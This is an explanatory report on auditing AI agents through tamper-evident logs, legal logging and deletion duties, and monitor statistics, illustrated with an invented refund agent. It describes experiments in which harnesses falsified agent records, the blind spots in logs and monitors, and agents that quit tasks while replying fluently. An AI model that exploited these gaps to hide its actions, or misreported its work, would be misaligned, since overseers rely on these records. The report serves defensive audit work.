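Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that hashes, signatures and checkpoints can't close this gap. The argument applies to the shop's claim that every refund above €200 in March had a manager's approval. In one possible history, the agent paid two such refunds, both approved. In another, it also paid a third without approval, and the harness left that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints.

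As with the missing approval field, an auditor who reads only this material can't tell whether the rule was kept or broken, because the evidence fits both. Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, since one authenticated refund above €200 is enough if it doesn't appear in a complete and independent list of approvals.

The auditor therefore needs a record that the shop's agent team doesn't write. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's record shows four. The gateway's record establishes that somebody sent a fourth email, but not that the agent did, because a person could have used the same account.

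Numbering events can also reveal some missing entries. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate recording components sit at the points where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. Each component numbers its entries in order. If the shop's payment component had entries 4,812 and 4,814 but no 4,813, an auditor would know an entry was missing. But a payment that bypassed the component would leave no gap, because it would never get a number.

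### Records that were false from the start

A hash chain preserves a false record just as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record and made its harness falsify the record in 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

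Omissions also occurred without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs in one set. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the missing calls only because they had a second record.

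They kept that second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It captured every model request and reply, every program started and every file changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed all 28 falsifications in the aider test. In a stricter test, they fixed their comparison rules before running the agents. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although they did find SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of those.

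The agents were all coding agents, and no task ran for more than seven minutes. The ledger also has blind spots. The last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic doesn't contain it. A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record, and the log will then contain the false result too. The researchers tested this by changing failed software tests into passes. They caught all 11 cases by checking the test programs' exit codes, which the ledger had recorded separately.

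An operator could rewrite the ledger as well, so the researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies. All 708 model calls matched exactly. The shop could use its model provider as an outside source for what the model received and returned.

Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

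If the agent's chat window logs that a manager clicked "yes", the software that needed the approval also wrote the record of it. Zhao distinguishes such a confirmation from a grant, which a separate authorization server issues for a specific action. A grant for a €450 refund on one order would be much stronger evidence, though it still wouldn't show that the manager understood what she was approving.

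### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in a single system of about 1,500 lines of Python. It records an action in five steps:

1. The recorder writes the action's details in a strict binary format. Identical data always produce identical bytes, which ordinary JSON text doesn't guarantee, and without this an honest record could fail its own check.
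2. It adds the previous record's hash.
3. After every 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree and computes its root, Mₜ.
4. It links this root to the previous batch by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁).
5. It publishes Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

The sensitive text stays off the blockchain. With encryption turned on, each record has its own key, so the shop can let an auditor read three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The shop can also destroy keys to make old text unreadable while the hashes remain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that if the shop deletes the proofs as well, nobody can verify the log before that point.

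The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each. A fork is a second version of the log that shares its beginning with the original. The table gives the share of attempts they detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
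| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate was 90% because one of the ten positions tested was the last record, the only one where the chain missed an edit. Across all 10,000 positions the rate would be close to 100%, but an intruder who changed only the last record would never be caught.

The 100% results also depend on what the intruder can reach. The Merkle tree protects the last record because the recorder has already saved its hash as part of the batch. If an intruder could rebuild the batch too, an auditor would need the published root or a copy stored elsewhere to detect the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that such a copy is also needed to detect whether someone cut off the end of the log after a break-in. They also state that completeness isn't a goal, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace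 in the log.

### What protected logging costs

In the same tests, recording an event with the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes. The abstract describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. Plain JSON logging on the same machine took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. These events were synthetic, but replaying 38 events from five real coding runs showed a similar pattern with shorter times.

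The slowest 1% of events took at least about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A company could sign these transactions in the background. The published figures for other systems differ mainly because they cover different work.

| System | Time per event or request | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP | 0.73 µs | Writing one hash-chained entry |
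| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 µs, median | Formatting, hashing and storing one event |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | 174 µs, average | All checks on a request with one tool call, mostly verifying signatures |
| Firewall reported by Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms, median | Extracting the call, sending it to a checking service, classifying it and applying the rules |

*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a control layer built into an operating system. The very low time it reports suggests that much of the Agent Flight Recorder's time comes from running in Python, although the two systems use different hash functions and records.

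The 8.3-millisecond figure comes from 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, a program that decides whether to allow a call before the agent can make it. The same process produces signed, hash-chained records. Contacting the service and checking the call probably take up most of the delay, since hashing takes so little time. One call in 20 took longer than 14.7 milliseconds, and one in 100 took longer than 23.1.

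Recording the shop's 100,000 daily actions at 48 microseconds each would take 4.8 seconds of computing time and about 51 megabytes of storage a day. Checking every action first, at 8.3 milliseconds each, would add about 14 minutes of waiting spread over the day. A single model call usually takes at least a second, so customers would be unlikely to notice either delay. These figures don't include the time a manager takes to approve a refund, which would be far longer.

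### A public ledger or a simple witness?

Publishing a root every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated these prices after measuring the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, so the dollar amounts will change with fees. At the shop's rate, the cheaper option would cost about $840 a year and leave just under 90 seconds of records unprotected at any time.

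With a public ledger, two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust, because anyone with the record and its proof can check them against the same published root. The root also remains available if the shop goes out of business. Somebody still has to keep the records, since nobody can reconstruct a lost refund record from its hash. Publishing a hash supports proof of "existence and integrity" (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026), but it doesn't prove that the record was true or complete.

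Many companies don't need a ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They add that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. They compared these options in theory but didn't test them against one another.

The shop's disputes would mostly be with customers, its payment provider or a regulator. An outside auditor who stored a count and a hash every minute would detect almost all the same changes. A second, unconnected auditor would provide a backup if the first lost its checkpoints or helped the shop cheat. A public ledger makes more sense when agents from different companies deal with each other and neither company will accept the other's choice of auditor.

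Either way, the shop could delay a checkpoint while it rewrote the latest records. An auditor who expects a message every minute can report it when one doesn't arrive. With a public ledger, the shop would have to appoint someone to watch for missing entries.

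## What does the law require to be logged, kept, deleted and re-approved?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires companies to keep automatic logs for some agents, but it doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. EU data protection law, however, gives customers a right to have their data deleted. A company therefore has to work out which records it must keep, for how long, and which it must be able to delete.

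### Which agents must keep logs

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, health insurance pricing and emergency calls. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

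These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

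| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decides refunds for an online shop | No | Retail refunds aren't on the list |
| Decides which customers may pay in instalments | Yes, from December 2027 | It judges people's creditworthiness |
| Filters job applications | Yes, from December 2027 | Recruitment is on the list |
| Looks for payment fraud | Usually no | The entry on credit excludes fraud detection |
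| Controls a safety function in a medical device | Usually yes, from August 2028 | The device already needs an outside assessment |

The AI Act therefore doesn't require the shop to log what its refund agent does, although the shop must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. Only agents with a listed use are likely to be high-risk, although Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, for example if they perform a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. Help Net Security thinks this exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so some borderline cases may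 become clearer.

Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by their compliance date are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. An agent that changes every week could lose this exemption almost at once, or keep it for years if nobody regards any single change as significant.

### Six months of actions, ten years of changes

Suppose the shop builds a second agent that decides who may pay in instalments. The shop is then both the agent's provider (the company that develops a system and puts it into service) and its deployer (the company that uses it).

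artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the main logging rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime, and the logs must serve three purposes. They must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act doesn't specify what data most systems should record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The verifiers' names are the closest thing in Article 12 to an approval field. The shop could leave such a field out of the credit agent's log and still argue that the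 log served the three purposes, though the argument would be weak if the agent's own rules required approvals.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change it. Six months is short for lending, because a borrower may take years to discover that a loan was unsuitable.

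The provider must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation must describe the relevant changes the provider made during the system's life. Three years after a disputed decision, an auditor might therefore learn when one set of credit rules replaced another but find no record of any decision made under either. The shop can avoid this by keeping records of selected decisions for as long as a customer could bring a claim.

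Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Deployers must also monitor the system and pass on relevant information. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists guidance on this monitoring among the documents the Commission has yet to publish.

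Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, in a narrower sense than the one described earlier. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, the credit agent might wrongly reject everyone from one district. Nobody there would get the chance to repay a loan, so the next round of training data would contain no evidence of the mistake.

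### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including credit, the provider does this without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) deals specifically with systems that keep learning. Changes to them don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Four invented changes to the credit agent show how this might work:

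- The shop retrains the model every month on repayment data, within limits on error rates that it set in the first assessment. It doesn't need a new assessment.
- The shop rewords the agent's refusal message. It probably doesn't need a new assessment, as long as the change doesn't affect compliance.
- The model's supplier replaces the model, which the documentation hadn't anticipated. The shop needs a new assessment if the replacement affects accuracy or another requirement.
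- The shop starts using the agent to screen job applicants. It needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed.

These rules work best when somebody decides on a change, describes it and releases it, but an agent's memory changes without those steps. After a few conversations, the credit agent might save a note that income from seasonal work is unreliable, which could affect who gets credit. The shop can describe in advance how the memory works and what kinds of notes it may hold, but it can't list every note.

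It is also hard to know beforehand whether a change will affect compliance. Even Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages had an unexpected effect. A shop that made three updates a week would have to make this judgement each time. Each update might be too small to count, but together they could produce an agent quite different from the one the shop first assessed. The Act's definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding changes up.

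Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. A bank that buys a credit agent and rewrites its rules could therefore become responsible for assessing and documenting the system.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way of approving changes in advance. Congress gave it clear authority to do so in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

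The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same version.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
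3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

In an invented example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version detects only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

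Using the same software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan, because that is a new use. The plan also doesn't cover types of change it doesn't describe or, usually, changes to the plan itself. In these cases the manufacturer has to apply the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Both the FDA's plan and Article 43(4) depend on describing changes before they happen. The FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act most providers of stand-alone systems do their own assessment. The FDA also recommends limiting a plan to changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A shop could write a comparable plan for retraining its credit agent, with a test and a threshold, but not for letting the agent save any lesson it finds useful, because that doesn't define a change to test.

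The FDA's requirement to consider the changes together is especially useful for agents because it addresses the gap in the AI Act's definition, where many small updates can add up to a large one. An operator could do the same by testing each new version against both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

### Deleting from a log that nobody may alter

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that contains personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If a customer mentions an illness while asking for a refund, the shop rarely needs to keep that detail. It can also log an order number instead of the full delivery address when the address isn't needed.

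Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, for example when a company no longer needs their data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company normally has to respond within a month. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs them for legal claims. Since the refund agent isn't high-risk, the shop can't cite the AI Act's six-month rule. Tax and accounting law will usually require the shop to keep the record of the payment, but not the whole conversation that led to it.

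Deleting data conflicts most directly with keeping a permanent log when the log is a hash chain, because removing a record breaks the chain just as tampering would. A common compromise is to keep the text in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the log. The shop can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

Short or predictable content can be recovered from its hash by guessing. Suppose the log replaces each customer's eight-digit number with a hash. There are only 100 million possible numbers, so a computer making ten million guesses a second would find the right one within ten seconds.

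A keyed hash, such as HMAC(k, m), mixes a secret key k into the calculation for the message m, so nobody can test a guess without the key. If every record has its own key, the shop can destroy the key along with the text, leaving a string in the log that nobody can connect to the customer by guessing. Until then, an auditor needs the key to check the record. Using one key for all records would make it easier to find every entry about a customer, but it would also link those entries to each other, and nobody could check any of the log once the key was destroyed.

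The shop could instead encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key when asked to delete the record, an option the Agent Flight Recorder offers. The record can still be read if a backup holds a copy of the key, and the encryption must stay secure for as long as anyone has the encrypted text. The log should store a hash of the encrypted text, because a plain hash of the original would let someone test guesses about its contents even after the key was destroyed.

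### Is a hash still personal data?

Whether the hash is personal data depends on who holds it and what other information they can get. The GDPR covers information about a person who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. While the shop still has the customer's record, it can match the hash to her, so the hash is personal data for the shop.

An outside witness that stores only the hash may not hold personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. The root of a Merkle tree is safer to share than the hash of a single record, because anyone testing a guess about a record's contents would also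 need the neighbouring hashes.

Regulators are more cautious about deletion. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. France's regulator wrote in 2018 that destroying a key comes close to erasure, but it did not treat the two as equivalent. A company that destroys both the text and the key has a good argument that it has erased the data, but regulators might not accept it.

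Copies elsewhere in the agent are a bigger practical problem. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in information derived from it, such as a summary or a learned procedure. If the refund agent has condensed a customer's complaints into a stored note, deleting the complaints leaves the note in place. The shop can find and delete such notes only if it recorded their sources when the agent wrote them, which makes the log longer.

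Each compromise leaves the auditor with less evidence. Once the shop has erased the record of a €450 refund, the chain can still show that a record existed at that position, but not whether a manager approved the payment. The shop could keep the amount, the rule version and the approval, and delete the customer's name and messages. It should also log the time of the deletion, the reason for it and the person who carried it out. Otherwise an auditor couldn't distinguish a customer's deletion request from an attempt to hide a mistake. A dishonest shop could still invent a request unless a separate system receives the requests.

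### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

OpenAI faced this conflict in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. It normally removed chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but the publishers argued that those chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

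The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI doesn't store. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

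OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October, so it could return to its usual deletion practice for new chats. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

For European users, the order was hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or national law, so a US order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims is broader, but it covers only data necessary for the claim, and probably not every deleted conversation was necessary.

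The order also affected companies that had built agents on OpenAI's models. If the shop had used the API without a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy of a customer's conversation even after the shop deleted its own. A model provider's copies can help an auditor check the shop's log, but the shop can't always delete them. Before promising to erase a customer's data, the shop needs to know what its suppliers keep and what could force them to keep it longer.

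### Standards still in draft

Companies that want more precise instructions than Article 12 gives are waiting for two technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and the European prEN 18229-1, which covers logging and human oversight. Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that both were still drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a full text.

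The European standard matters more for the AI Act. Once the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following an unfinished draft gives no such protection. A Help Net Security writer who is building a log-signing tool argues that a chain of signed records would satisfy the aim of Article 12. Such a chain would strengthen the evidence, but Article 12 doesn't require one.

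### The UK regulator's approach

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write separate rules for AI. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new requirements. Firms remain responsible under existing rules for what their AI does.

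The FCA expects firms to set up accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deploying agents. It also encourages them to keep an inventory of their agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA warns against relying too heavily on a person to catch errors. If staff repeatedly have to step in, firms should consider changing the model or how they use it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms should also consider contracts that give them notice when a supplier updates its model.

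The FCA found that firms without formal processes for testing and approving AI had gaps in their documentation and auditability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also found other firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

In a speech on the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, went further than the paper. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that she said the rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. To report both, a firm needs a record of actions that caused harm and of those it blocked or reversed in time.

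The FCA followed this in November with a statement on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should prepare for customers who send their own agents. Firms need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. If one agent requests a payment and another approves it, the firm's record would have to include the customer's authority as well as the firm's own.

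## Can anyone find a fault among millions of recorded actions?

A company that keeps every record a regulator might ask for still has to find the few that matter. As its agents take more actions, it pays more to store and search the records and to judge whether each action was right. Storage and search stay fairly cheap as the record grows, but judging becomes expensive because a person or a model has to review each action.

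### Storing and searching the record

Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte of audit records, so a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The refund agent produces far less, about 51 megabytes a day, so its records for a year would take up less than 20 gigabytes.

These figures leave out the full text, which can grow much faster because some harnesses resend the whole conversation with every call. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds two kilobytes to the prompt. Storing each new piece once takes 200 kilobytes, but storing the whole prompt at every step takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes, about 50 times as much. A company can avoid the duplication by storing each piece once and recording each prompt as a list of its pieces' hashes.

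Records of agents that work through a screen take up much more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for 1,000 transfers take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. The harness can't fetch these images again later, because the screen will have changed. It can save space by keeping only part of each image, or only the changes from one image to the next.

Searching is quick when the question is specific. The refund agent takes 36.5 million actions a year, and a database with a sorted index can find one order number among them in about 25 comparisons. Searching is harder when several companies hold parts of the record. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. The bank would need data from several organisations that don't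 share it with each other.

A search also needs a description of what to look for. The shop could search for mishandled split payments only after a customer had complained about one. To find a fault that nobody has described, someone has to judge the recorded actions directly.

### Ten faults in 100,000 actions

Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 100,000 daily actions are faulty (all the shop's figures here are illustrative). If staff review a random 1% of actions, the chance that their sample contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. At two minutes per action, the review takes 33 hours, a day's work for almost five people.

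Finding no faults is also weak evidence that the agent is working well. If the shop checks 1,000 random actions and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 300 faulty actions a day.

A monitor does better because it reads everything. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It then raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. The share of alarms that are true is:

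rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of actions that are faulty, r is the share of faults the monitor catches, and f is the share of sound actions it wrongly flags. With p = 0.0001, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.9%. Checking all the alarms takes about 34 hours, roughly as long as reviewing the random sample, but the staff can find nine faults instead of usually finding none.

The percentage is low mainly because faults are so rare. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 sound actions. If the shop grew tenfold and nothing else changed, it would get about 10,000 alarms a day and need 48 people to check them.

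This arithmetic holds only if reviewers recognise a fault when they see one. A reviewer who dismisses 111 false alarms for every true one may stop looking carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. They add that reviewing an agent's decision can require expertise in the field as well as skill at sorting alerts, for example to tell a defensible judgement about a bank client from a discriminatory one.

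### Reducing the reviewers' workload

The shop can find more faults in the same time by sampling where mistakes are likely or costly. Suppose 1,000 of the daily actions are refunds and these contain 6 of the 10 faults. If staff review 500 refunds and 500 other actions, they can expect to find about three faults a day, compared with one every ten days from a random sample. But the shop must already know where the risk lies. The sample has only about a 2% chance of including any of the four faults outside refunds. The shop still needs to sample the supposedly safe actions, because otherwise it would never learn that they had become risky.

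It can also use two monitors in sequence. A cheap one reads everything, and a slower, more accurate one reads only what the first has flagged. If the second keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff have about 58 alarms to check, 8 of them true, which takes two hours. The second monitor can't recover faults the first one missed, and it can discard faults the first one caught. The time saved depends on the two making different mistakes. If they use similar models and read the same text, the second may repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

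Anthropic has used this approach for its constitutional classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's outputs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one on the small share that looked risky cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Staging can therefore greatly reduce the computation that monitoring needs, but these figures don't measure how many agent faults it would catch.

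| Method | Items to review each day | Hours | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 actions | 33 | 0.1 |
| Half of refunds, plus 500 other actions | 1,000 actions | 33 | 3 |
| One monitor | 1,009 alarms | 34 | 9 |
| Two monitors in sequence | 58 alarms | 2 | 8 |

Grouping alarms by conversation saves staff time only if many alarms fall in the same conversations. Suppose the 100,000 actions come from 10,000 conversations with ten actions each. If the false alarms from the single monitor fall at random, they affect about 960 conversations, so grouping saves almost nothing. If an unusual product tends to set off five alarms in the same conversation, the 1,000 false alarms come from only about 200 conversations, which staff could check in about 13 hours at four minutes each. Reading whole conversations also lets staff notice mistakes that no single action reveals,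 such as a promise the agent never kept.

### How good are real monitors?

A monitor that catches 90% of faults with a 1% false-alarm rate would be very good. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested had a 29.3% false-alarm rate, and at that rate the shop would have to check about 2,900 conversations a day.

Mistakes that cause no error message are especially hard to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 runs by retail and airline service agents from τ-bench, of which 596 had failed. In most of these failures, the agent stopped before finishing the task and gave a fluent reply.

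Each monitor's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. A language model asked to judge the runs scored 0.43, no better than chance, and called 99% of them failures. A monitor that counted the steps in each run scored 0.72. The best monitor scored 0.79. It compared the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, with those from successful runs. On a smaller set of failures with no tool errors, its score fell to 0.62.

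The judge was a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the agent was also fairly weak, so a stronger judge might do better. But Naagarajan and Streif cite another study in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on a newer version of τ-bench. A company that rents a closed model can't use their own monitor, because the provider doesn't normally expose the activations.

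Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review, since most of its alarms would be false when failures are rare. The shop's staff could read the 100 most suspicious conversations each day. This sets the workload in advance, but on a day with many failures, some faulty conversations will go unread.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once the shop knows that a conversation failed, it has to find out where. In 2025 language models were poor at this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run has labels for the agent and the step that caused the failure. The best of three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

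*TRAIL* (2025) also found low scores on 148 traces containing 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the location and the type of error right 18% of the time on general assistant tasks and 5% on software tasks. Three of the eight models tested couldn't process the full traces.

Results have improved a lot since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model work through a failed run in four stages:

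1. It links each step to the earlier results and instructions that the step used.
2. It lists the steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected later.
4. It picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in that ranking at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The links between these steps pointed to step 16 as the fault, which matched the label.

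Using the model GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of Who&When's 184 traces and the agent at fault in 72.3%. The best of seven other methods found the step in 43.5% with the same model. In June, *FALAT* (2026), which also follows dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on the shorter traces and 29.1% on the longer ones.

Newer models also do much better, even without an elaborate method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent closed models directly. The best scores were 52.4% on Who&When's short traces, which average 9 steps, and 39.3% on its long ones, which average 29. The percentages imply that they tested only 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so one long trace changes the score by almost four points.

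| Study | Test data | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | Who&When, short and long traces | 46.0% and 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Part of Who&When, short and long traces | 52.4% and 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, 184 traces | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | 80.3% |

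The 80.3% in the last row depends heavily on the test data. When Deng and colleagues simply gave GLM-5.2 the whole trace and asked for the faulty step, it was right 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro but only 17.9% of the time on the original set. *CatchBench* (2026) describes the full Who&When Pro collection as 12,326 runs with deliberately injected errors, which may stand out more than errors an agent makes by itself. Some of these runs also have more than one accepted answer.

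A human reviewer may not need the exact step. If answers within three steps of the right one count as correct, Deng and colleagues' method scores 71.7% on Who&When, and simply giving the model the whole trace scores 68.5%. The simpler method would therefore be almost as good for a reviewer who reads the surrounding steps anyway. But this measure is generous, because a window of three steps on either side covers most of a nine-step trace.

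### Some failures have no single faulty step

Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. These definitions can give different answers for the same run. In the coffee-machine refund, the agent's first mistake was to pay the €80 without checking the gift-card ledger. It could still have checked the ledger and paid the remaining €40 until it closed the conversation. The first definition points to the missed check and the second to the closing of the conversation.

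Naagarajan and Streif found that this problem affects most failures in their data. They replayed each failed run to look for an action after which the agent could no longer complete the task, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail tasks. In the other failures, the agent had left something undone, so the label marked the point where it gave up.

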